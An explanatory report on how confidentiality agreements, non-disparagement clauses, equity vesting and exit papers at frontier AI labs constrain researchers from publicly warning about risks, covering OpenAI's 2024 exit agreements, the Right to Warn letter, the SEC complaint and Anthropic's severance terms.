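# How employment contracts shape what AI lab researchers can say publicly about risk

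## What AI lab researchers sign, and how it limits what they can say

Researchers at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, sign legal documents between accepting a job and leaving it that govern how much of what they learn about the dangers of their employer's systems they may repeat, and to whom. Most of the terms are also common at software and drug companies. They are especially important in AI because lab staff test models before outsiders have access and see results the company never publishes, so they often learn of a risk before anyone else does. The terms drew wide attention in May 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it or risk losing company stock they had already earned.

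Suppose a researcher on a lab's testing team finds that an unreleased model gives a beginner usable help with making a dangerous pathogen. She thinks people outside the company ought to know. Whether she may tell them depends on five documents, most of which she accepted before she had seen the model.

### The documents, from hiring to departure

The offer letter states the job, the salary and the grant of equity (a stake in the company). It contains little about speech, but it usually makes the job conditional on signing a confidentiality and invention agreement. The invention half gives the company ownership of what the employee creates at work. The confidentiality half, often called an NDA (non-disclosure agreement), is a promise not to disclose non-public information learned at work, whether or not it is true or flattering.

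Labs seldom publish these agreements, but some become public through lawsuits. In *X.AI Corp. v. Li* (2025), a suit against the former engineer Xuechen Li, Elon Musk's AI company quotes the agreement that every employee must sign. It defines confidential information to include trade secrets, source code, know-how and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. That would presumably cover the news that a model had failed a safety test, since a rival could use it, even if the failure mattered to the public. The duty lasts "during and after" employment, and employees may disclose or publish such information only if their job requires it or an xAI officer expressly authorises it. When they leave, employees certify that they have returned everything, and they must let the company check their own computers for remaining copies. They also agree in advance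 that even a threatened breach does xAI irreparable injury, which should make it easier for the company to get a court order before anything is disclosed.

Under an agreement like this, the tester may not tell a journalist what the pathogen test found, but she may say that the lab's safety report describes too few biological tests, because that report is public.

A code of conduct, usually a handbook plus a set of policies, turns some of these duties into grounds for discipline. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists disclosing confidential information to third parties, "including media leaks", and using unauthorised communication channels as examples of misconduct. A tester who moved her results to a private chat group to ask colleagues what to do could break the rule on channels without telling any outsiders. Raising the same results in a launch meeting would comply with the policy.

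Publication review requires researchers to get their employer's approval before they publish a paper or post or give a talk. It grows out of the confidentiality agreement, because an employer that requires an officer's permission to publish needs a process for granting or refusing it. Review could stop the tester's paper on the pathogen result, but it doesn't apply to what she reports to a government agency.

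Equity affects what employees say indirectly, by giving them something to lose. Stock normally vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments, and an employee who leaves or is dismissed loses whatever has not yet vested. Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, gives the standard start-up schedule as four years with a one-year "cliff", before which nothing vests. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), and xAI made a similar change. The aim, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), was to let new staff "take risks without fear of being let go" before they received any stock. OpenAI presumably had bold engineering in mind, but the same reasoning applies equally to speaking candidly.

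If the tester went to the press in her second year and the lab dismissed her for it, she could lose half of her grant or more. If she gave the same warning a day after resigning, she would lose no unvested stock, because she would already have given it up. Her vested stock ought to be safe in either case, whatever she says. The OpenAI exit papers caused so much anger because they put vested stock at risk.

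Even vested stock is hard to sell while the company is private. Employees generally sell it through a tender offer, which the company organises for its staff. Companies sometimes arrange individual sales too, as xAI did for Li, who sold about $7 million of stock in the summer of 2025. Controlling who may sell, and when, gives a company leverage over former staff even if their contracts don't restrict speech. For example, a former tester may keep her opinion of the lab's biological testing to herself until she has sold all her stock.

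The last contract is the separation agreement, which the company offers when a researcher leaves. It usually provides money or other benefits in return for giving up legal claims and accepting new duties. The researcher may have to promise not to criticise the company, even with public facts or opinion (a non-disparagement clause), and to keep the agreement itself secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause from OpenAI's old exit papers that required the signer to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". A tester who accepts a non-disparagement clause may no longer post that the published safety report is thin, though she still could if she turned the money down. Companies can also put the clause in the employment contract. Google DeepMind's employment contracts had a lifetime ban on criticism, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but the company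 has since changed the contracts of new hires.

### Inside facts and public criticism

People tend to confuse confidentiality and non-disparagement promises, which are both often called "NDAs", but each restricts statements that the other doesn't. Confidentiality depends on where a fact came from, while non-disparagement depends on how a statement affects the company's reputation.

| | Critical of the lab | Not critical |
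|---|---|---|
| Uses facts from inside | "Our unreleased model helped a beginner with a pathogen." Breaks both promises. | "Our unreleased model refused every pathogen question." Breaks confidentiality only. |
| Uses public facts | "The published safety report skips the obvious biological tests." Breaks non-disparagement only. | "The published report covers more tests than last year's." Breaks neither. |

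The OpenAI papers became notorious for the restriction in the lower left cell. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, objects that former staff would have had to avoid criticising the company for life, "even on the basis of publicly known facts".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in 2024. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, quotes him as saying that he was still under the confidentiality obligations from his first day, but "I didn't take on any additional obligations when I left". He could say that he had lost confidence in the company, but he could not disclose the internal evidence for it.

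The freedom to criticise a lab without revealing confidential information is of limited use to the public. Outsiders can already criticise a lab from its published documents, and confidentiality covers what only an insider could add. An insider's opinion still carries some weight, because listeners will assume that it rests on more than they can see, but they can't check it. The thirteen current and former OpenAI and DeepMind employees who signed the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 asked labs to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI has dropped its standard non-disparagement clause but kept its confidentiality restrictions. In announcing its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) writes that revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited" for current and former employees, apart from disclosures that the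 law protects.

Either promise can silence people without ever reaching a court. American law generally lets competent adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy, and few people turn down a job over the hiring paperwork. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but a researcher cannot know beforehand whether they would do so in her case. LawAI argues that this uncertainty alone is a strong deterrent.

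### Who may hear a warning

Legal protection also depends a good deal on who receives the information. The possible recipients, roughly in order of distance from the company, are managers, the board, a regulator, an outside evaluator, and the press and the public. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other punishment for having spoken up. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content and its recipient. If the tester tells the California Attorney General that her lab has broken the state's AI transparency act, she makes a protected disclosure, but telling a podcast host the same thing generally doesn't count as one.

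Confidentiality agreements don't stop employees from warning their own managers, so the only danger in doing so is retaliation. *Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a complaint the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed for the former xAI researcher Devin Kim, alleges that from December 2024 he pressed his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, and the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, about the risks of the chatbot Grok, including that it could give usable guidance on bombs or biological weapons. According to Kim, Ba answered that "AI safety is useless" and dismissed him on 15 September 2025, the week he planned to present his findings to the leadership. Kim also ties his warnings to weapons-control and consumer law, probably because the California statute he sues under protects employees who report lawbreaking, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any law.

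If Kim's account is right, his dismissal was the most obvious kind of retaliation. OpenAI defines retaliation more broadly in its own policy, which includes a pattern of isolating someone who raised a concern but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". So a poor rating would be retaliation if the tester got it for her warning, but not if she got it for her missed deadlines. It can be very hard for an outsider to tell which was the reason.

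An OpenAI employee with a safety concern can take it to the compliance team or to an anonymous hotline that the same team runs. Compliance, with expert advice, may send it to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision, in which case the concern doesn't reach senior leadership or the board.

Employees are better protected when they report to regulators. OpenAI tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority and need not notify the company first. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret, provided they do so in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law, although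 a 2025 California law, SB 53, separately prohibits retaliation for some reports of catastrophic risk.

Disclosures to outside evaluators have much less protection than disclosures to the regulator. These evaluators are independent organisations, such as METR, that test a lab's models or examine its incidents. Their staff may understand the pathogen result better than any official would, but they are neither officials nor, as a rule, lawyers, so the federal immunity does not protect someone who confides in them. The tester may show METR whatever the lab has agreed to share, but if she passes on a result that the lab held back, she depends on the lab's goodwill. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information suggests that this goodwill may be limited. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi,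 2026) links the dismissals to questions about independent testing.

Disclosures to the press or the public get the least legal protection. The European Union protects them more than most jurisdictions do, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI explains in the European appendix to its policy that the law may protect a public disclosure if an earlier report did not lead to timely action, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to the authorities would invite retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Otherwise, an employee who talks to a newspaper may have no protection.

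### Why employers want these terms

Employers have good reasons for some of these restrictions, most obviously to prevent theft. xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files to his own storage on the day he received the last of the money for his shares, and that he resigned three days later, having already accepted an offer from OpenAI. LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which are the most expensive part of it to reproduce) by hiring the right employee. Few firms would spend billions on research under such a law.

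Security is a related reason for secrecy. OpenAI cites the implications of its technology for American national security when it explains why its secrecy rules outlast employment. Another reason is that some technical details are dangerous. If a tester finds that a model helps with pathogens, her best proof is the questions she asked and the answers it gave, which an attacker would also want. She might do better to publish the conclusion and show the proof to a few people in confidence.

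The subtlest reason for confidentiality is that it protects frank internal debate. Engineers who expect their messages to appear in a newspaper will write fewer of them, and risks that nobody writes down are less likely to be fixed. This argument holds only where internal debate works. If Kim's account is accurate, xAI's managers did not want to have the discussion that confidentiality would have protected.

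These reasons support confidentiality but do little to justify non-disparagement clauses, because a former employee can criticise a published report without revealing secrets or technical instructions. A company may reasonably want to pay to settle one bitter dispute quietly, but that is a weak reason for a standard clause. Companies can also stretch the good reasons for confidentiality too far. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. Lawmakers can address most of that concern by protecting only reports to an office equipped to keep them confidential.

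Four questions help in judging a contract term. The first is whether it restricts only the sharing of inside facts or any criticism at all. The second is whom it stops the researcher from talking to, since a ban on talking to newspapers restricts her much less than one that also covers regulators. The third is what she risks by speaking, whether that is her job, unvested stock, stock she has already earned, or a lawsuit. The fourth is who can see the term and who can enforce it. If she may not disclose that she has agreed to stay silent, the public may mistake her silence for approval.

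## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity, 2024

Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI with vested equity signed a contract promising never to criticise the company. They also promised to keep the contract secret, so outsiders could not learn why former staff said so little about OpenAI. The company got them to sign by threatening the equity they had already earned.

### How the threat worked

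OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which gave the holder a claim on the company's future profits and otherwise worked much like stock. Many employees got more from their units than from their salaries. Vox, the news site that broke the story, reported that employees tended to regard vested units as permanently theirs, like salary they had already been paid.

Under the papers that new employees signed, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their equity units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over things that have already happened, so even someone who read the line closely had little reason to worry about it. Few people seem to have thought about it.

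The release that OpenAI sent to departing employees went much further, with a non-disparagement clause that had no end date and a requirement to keep the agreement itself secret. Signers also agreed not to recruit OpenAI's staff or interfere with its relationships with investors and suppliers. Anyone who broke the promise of silence would owe OpenAI for all the damage it suffered, without limit, so a critical blog post could in principle have cost them more than they owned.

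Companies usually offer something new, such as severance, in return for the promises in an exit agreement. OpenAI offered only to let departing employees keep equity they already had. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". One former employee who signed later wrote that, according to more recent legal advice, the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Employees may even have been able to keep their equity without signing OpenAI's version. The papers they signed on joining required a general release, and a leaver could perhaps have had her own lawyer draft a plain one. But she would have risked losing most of her savings if that reading was wrong.

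Departing employees often had much less than 60 days to decide whether to sign. Vox reviewed two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, the company reminded them that refusing to sign could affect their equity and said "we're just doing things by the book".

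OpenAI also threatened to keep people who refused to sign from selling their equity. After one man declined to sign and hired a lawyer, the company stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him he would be shut out of future tender offers. Staff could sell their units only at sales that OpenAI arranged, so he would own units he could not turn into money, which was nearly the same as losing them. The company could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity. This threat was probably also easier to defend, since a company can more plausibly claim discretion over whom it invites to a sale than over property it has already handed out.

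OpenAI based its threat to vested equity on the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled employees' equity. Vox obtained those documents and the papers that departing employees received.

| Document | Relevant terms | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Leavers lose vested units unless they sign a release within 60 days. The company may cut a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, and decides who may sell in a tender offer. | Sam Altman, chief executive |
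| Separation letter | Leavers must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement with the secrecy and non-disparagement terms | Leavers keep vested units in return for signing. | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

OpenAI's power over dismissed employees is the most alarming item in the table for anyone thinking of raising a concern while still at the company. Even if she had signed the release, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed after she raised a concern could have lost her vested units "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

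### Kokotajlo's refusal and the leak to Vox

Daniel Kokotajlo had been at OpenAI for about two years when he refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) valued the equity he risked at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company later, though he wasn't sure what he would want to say. Afterwards, he was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

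He could not have known it when he refused, but he may have lost nothing. A few weeks later, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed.

The promise followed a week of bad publicity. On 17 May 2024, shortly after the leaders of OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI had resigned, Piper (2024) revealed the agreement in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. People had been guessing at the reasons for the resignations, and now learned that former staff had contractual reasons not to explain them. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and that the exit papers should never have contained the provision. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

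On 22 May, Vox published the documents in the table. Altman's signature appears three times on the incorporation papers, though he may have signed without reading the clauses, since chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers draft. Kwon told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the story broke. He did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, but he apologised for the distress to former staff. On the most generous reading, OpenAI maintained the threat for about five years without its chief executive noticing, and its staff were still pressing people to sign in the spring of 2024.

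### What the release left in place

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from the clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

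A mutual clause binds both sides, so the company may not criticise the former employee either. OpenAI had some reason to treat these clauses separately, because a leaver might have wanted to keep that protection. The exception covered few people, but it may have included some of the best-informed potential critics, since those senior enough to negotiate a mutual clause were probably among the people who knew most about the company. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox reports, later named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as someone with a mutual clause, and thought the leaders who had left to found Anthropic probably had them too.

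One former employee received an email releasing him from the non-disparagement clause and wanted to announce it, then realised that he had also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. He asked for permission and spoke only after getting it. In some emails, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, while in others it released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Recipients of the narrower email had good reason to wonder whether they could mention it. The legal force of these emails was also in some doubt, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change.

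OpenAI's statement on vested units did not cover tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". That addresses people who join a competitor, but would not necessarily reassure those who criticise OpenAI or refuse to sign a document. Piper urged the company to promise not to exclude anyone from tender offers for either of those reasons.

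OpenAI's control over share sales should matter less if the company goes public, since former staff could then sell on the stock market after any initial lock-up period. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it* (2026). In the meantime, former staff can still have a great deal tied up in the company. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own firm, told Fortune (2026) that he was "sort of stressing" about his locked-up vested equity, which was a "huge proportion of my net worth". He was presumably worried more about its value than about retaliation, but someone in his position still has a strong interest in not harming the company.

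### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the release, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, signed by name, and two signed anonymously. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

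The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
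4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The first principle seems to be worded with the OpenAI case in mind. "Hindering" a benefit would include shutting someone out of a tender offer, which a promise not to cancel units would not cover.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. The signers wanted staff to be free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous channel existed, and accepted that staff should use that channel first once it did. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. An ordinary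 confidentiality agreement covers both, even though a researcher could describe a skipped safety test without helping a rival.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered the letter's principles one by one. It could point to earlier action on the first, and Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* noted that the company said it had reversed its exit policy. VentureBeat described the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had announced a week before the letter, as the company's attempt to meet safety concerns "on its own terms". Many of the committee's members sat on OpenAI's board, so it was not the independent recipient for concerns that the signers wanted. OpenAI has changed little on the fourth principle, given that its 2026 policy still lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

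### The complaint to the SEC

Also in June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that protects investors, about OpenAI's agreements. The SEC is not specifically responsible for AI risk, but its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The complaint therefore concerned reports to the government, and even if it had fully succeeded, it would not have given former staff a right to talk to newspapers.

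The whistleblowers' lawyers followed up on 1 July with a letter to the SEC's chair, which became public two weeks later. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm, lists four alleged violations: the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC; staff needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities; they could not disclose agreements that themselves broke securities law; and they had to give up the money that Congress offers to successful whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure term, to make the company tell all past and current staff about the violations and their right to report, and to fine it for each improper agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to fix what they called its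 culture of secrecy.

If the second allegation is correct, it is the most serious for the public. The tester in Section 1 might have thought she had to ask OpenAI before telling the government about her pathogen result. To check the allegation, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 and asked how many requests to disclose information to federal authorities OpenAI had received from employees since 2023, and whether it had allowed each one (Grassley, 2024). He also asked for the revised agreements and a list of any SEC investigations of the company.

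No outcome of the complaint appears to have become public by December 2026. In July 2024, the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC generally investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it, so the lack of news doesn't show that it did nothing. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled* describes a separate SEC inquiry, begun before the complaint, into whether OpenAI's investors had received misleading information. The agency examined Altman's internal communications as part of that inquiry.

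The SEC still enforces the rule against other companies. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements in which senior staff gave up any whistleblower award, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Those agreements closely resemble the ones described in the last of the four allegations against OpenAI.

### Whether the clause kept people quiet

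The documents leave little doubt that the threat to equity made people sign, and Vox reports that most departing employees gave in. It is much harder to tell whether signing kept them quiet.

Around the end of May 2024, members of the online forum LessWrong compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and concluded that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreements. By then, only five had said publicly that the company had released them from theirs. An early version of the list included at least 12 people who had gone on to work in AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations. Secret agreements do the most harm in those jobs, because a reader of a favourable evaluation of an OpenAI model would want to know that its author had agreed never to criticise the company.

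But the figure of 500 is closer to the number of people who left than the number who signed. Geoffrey Irving, research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, replied that he had never owned OpenAI equity and had never, to his knowledge, been under such an agreement. Chris Painter of METR and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service had not signed either. The compilers removed all three from their list of people in prominent posts.

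The figure of five is also misleading because, according to Piper, the overwhelming majority of those who received the release email made no immediate public comment. She had kept in touch with about half a dozen former employees since before the release, and all of them told her that OpenAI had released them. Jacob Hilton, who had signed the exit agreement and later signed the Right to Warn letter, suggested that most people didn't want to be associated with a controversy, or didn't want to criticise their old employer anyway.

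One former employee, who signed the agreement and later worked at METR, could not recall worry about financial penalties ever influencing their decisions. They had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and it had mattered mostly because they wanted a reputation for keeping promises, so that labs would trust them with confidential information. They did think that many researchers held back their criticisms of labs, and they ranked the confidentiality agreements among the biggest causes. Another was informal power, since a lab could become less willing to collaborate, or make life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there, or fire them. The last was a wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October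 2026 allege that it punished them for being outspoken, which the company disputes.

Accounts like this are good evidence of how the clause could work. They show that some signers read it narrowly and that a person can feel a contract's influence without thinking about money.

These public comments are poor evidence of how many people kept quiet to protect their equity. Former staff who still feared for their units were the least likely to write about it on a public forum. The commenter from METR had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before, and the man who asked for permission to reveal his release had worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit and gave him no equity. People also dislike admitting that they kept quiet for money, and may not notice that they did. Hilton, who still had a financial interest in the company, thought enforcing the agreement would have made OpenAI look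 so bad that its main effect depended on how constrained each signer felt, which outsiders could see very little of. Some might have felt strongly constrained, and others might never have noticed the clause.

Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* described former employees as speaking out en masse in late May. One of its examples was Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who criticised OpenAI's decision-making, accountability and transparency the day before the release. Neither Krueger nor Kokotajlo was under the agreement. This is consistent with the clause silencing those who signed, but also with people who intended to criticise the company refusing to sign.

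The release should be a better test of whether the clause kept people quiet, because OpenAI freed hundreds of people within a few days. If the clause had been the main thing holding them back, a lot of criticism should have followed. The Right to Warn letter came quickly, and Hilton signed it soon after his release, but only seven former OpenAI employees signed, two of them anonymously. The test is rough, since many of the others still held units they could not sell and may not have trusted the release. They were also still bound by every confidentiality duty they had taken on when they joined.

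Confidentiality duties seem to have constrained even the most determined critic. When the letter came out, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there" (quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). He had been prepared to give up about $2 million to be able to say this publicly, but he still could not disclose the internal evidence for it.

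## Anthropic's separation terms, unvested equity and the Coxon resignation, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, paid some departing staff to promise not to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. It changed this practice only after the scandal at OpenAI, though it never threatened to take back stock that employees had already earned. Its researchers still lose a lot of unvested equity if they leave. In September 2026 one of them, Jacob Coxon, gave his up and warned the public about the company and its rivals.

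### The secret severance terms

In mid-2024, a few weeks after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had used similar ones. He said he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to say anything bad about the company and to keep the promise secret. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

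One of the people who signed an Anthropic separation agreement was Neel Nanda, the only current lab employee to put his name to the Right to Warn letter. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he explained that he had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and accepted a cash payment in return for signing. He had no equity for the company to threaten. When he signed the June 2024 letter, which asked AI companies to give up agreements like this, he was still bound by his own and could not mention it.

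Nanda later published the wording. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so even a true remark could have broken the promise if it was unflattering. The clause made exceptions for reporting crimes to the police, regulatory breaches to a regulator, and anything else that British whistleblowing law protects. In this respect it was better than the OpenAI agreements, which made no exception for reports to the SEC, according to the whistleblowers' complaint. But British law protects disclosures to the press only under strict conditions, and would hardly have covered a blog post arguing that Anthropic was worsening the race between labs. A second clause required both sides to keep the agreement's existence and the circumstances of his departure secret.

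Nanda signed under better conditions than most people in his position. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement, and he could have refused to sign and lost only the payment. He still accepted the ban on criticism, and later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. A good lawyer doesn't solve this problem, because the lawyer protects the client's interests, and much of the harm from the silence falls on the people who would have heard the criticism.

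Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum that the company had by default put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He wrote that Anthropic now thought using them by default conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

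A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of backing off only after the public criticism of OpenAI. The dates are consistent with this, since 1 June was nine days after OpenAI released its former staff. Anthropic also said nothing publicly about its own agreements until Habryka raised them.

McCandlish first said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could reveal them. Habryka objected that the agreements he knew of plainly forbade signers to do so, and Nanda said the same of his. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming that it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", and repeated that everyone could now talk about having signed one. He added that the company would honor its own obligations under such agreements, including mutual ones.

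Anthropic released Nanda from both clauses when he asked, although his agreement was mutual, a type OpenAI had left out of its general release. Unless they asked for the same release, other signers could reveal the agreement and raise safety concerns but had no promise from McCandlish that they could criticise anything else. McCandlish announced this in a forum comment, which another co-founder, Jack Clark, endorsed on Twitter. A former employee who followed neither the forum nor Clark's account could easily have missed it.

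The number of people who signed is not public. Companies typically offer severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off, and one employee who left Anthropic in June 2023 wrote that he had never received such an offer. Two current employees said they were under no such agreement, but this is weak evidence because employees usually receive these agreements when they leave.

Some forum users defended the company. One start-up founder had found both clauses in the severance templates from his investor and his law firm. He argued that a dismissed employee can tell a one-sided story that the company can't answer without legal risk, and that secrecy about the payment stops other leavers from demanding the same. Both reasons are fair, but a narrower contract would have met them by barring the signer from complaining about the dismissal or naming the sum, while leaving him free to say that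 he had signed and to criticise the company on other subjects.

Once he was free to speak, Nanda described himself as broadly a fan of Anthropic, and he had recommended safety jobs there to several friends. His biggest concern was its willingness to push AI capabilities forward without explaining its position clearly in public. This suggests that his clause had suppressed only mild criticism. Signers with harsher views may have left on worse terms, and they had less reason to come forward.

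Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the public document that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, has since committed it not to impose non-disparagement duties in a way that could discourage staff, former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Anthropic may still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause may not prevent signers from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. The right to reveal the clause matters because it lets readers take the clause into account when a former employee praises the company or says nothing.

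The commitment has two weaknesses. People could disagree about what counts as a safety concern. A failed pathogen test clearly does, but a complaint that the company had lobbied against a safety law might not. The policy is also voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic publishes each new version, including five in 2026. A departing employee would be safer if her own contract included the exception, but the confidentiality agreement would apply either way.

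### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving because neither company was "acting responsibly". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but had locked themselves into a race because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

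Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests, and Coxon left two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. How much he gave up is not public.

Kokotajlo had to risk his vested equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, whereas Coxon could have waited two months, collected his first shares and published the same post. Coxon gave up the shares to leave at once, which made him more credible.

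He still owned equity in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, so a sceptic might discount what he said about Anthropic. But he was harder on OpenAI, whose staff he thought had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If the post affected the value of his stock, it probably lowered it. Under the exit papers OpenAI used until 2024, he would have had to promise not to write such a post or risk losing that stock.

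Axios loosely described Coxon as a whistleblower in its headline. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Outsiders have little way to check these forecasts and judgements of motive.

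More unusually, people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and noted that he was speaking only for himself. Both men presumably had unvested stock, and the company was about two months from going public.

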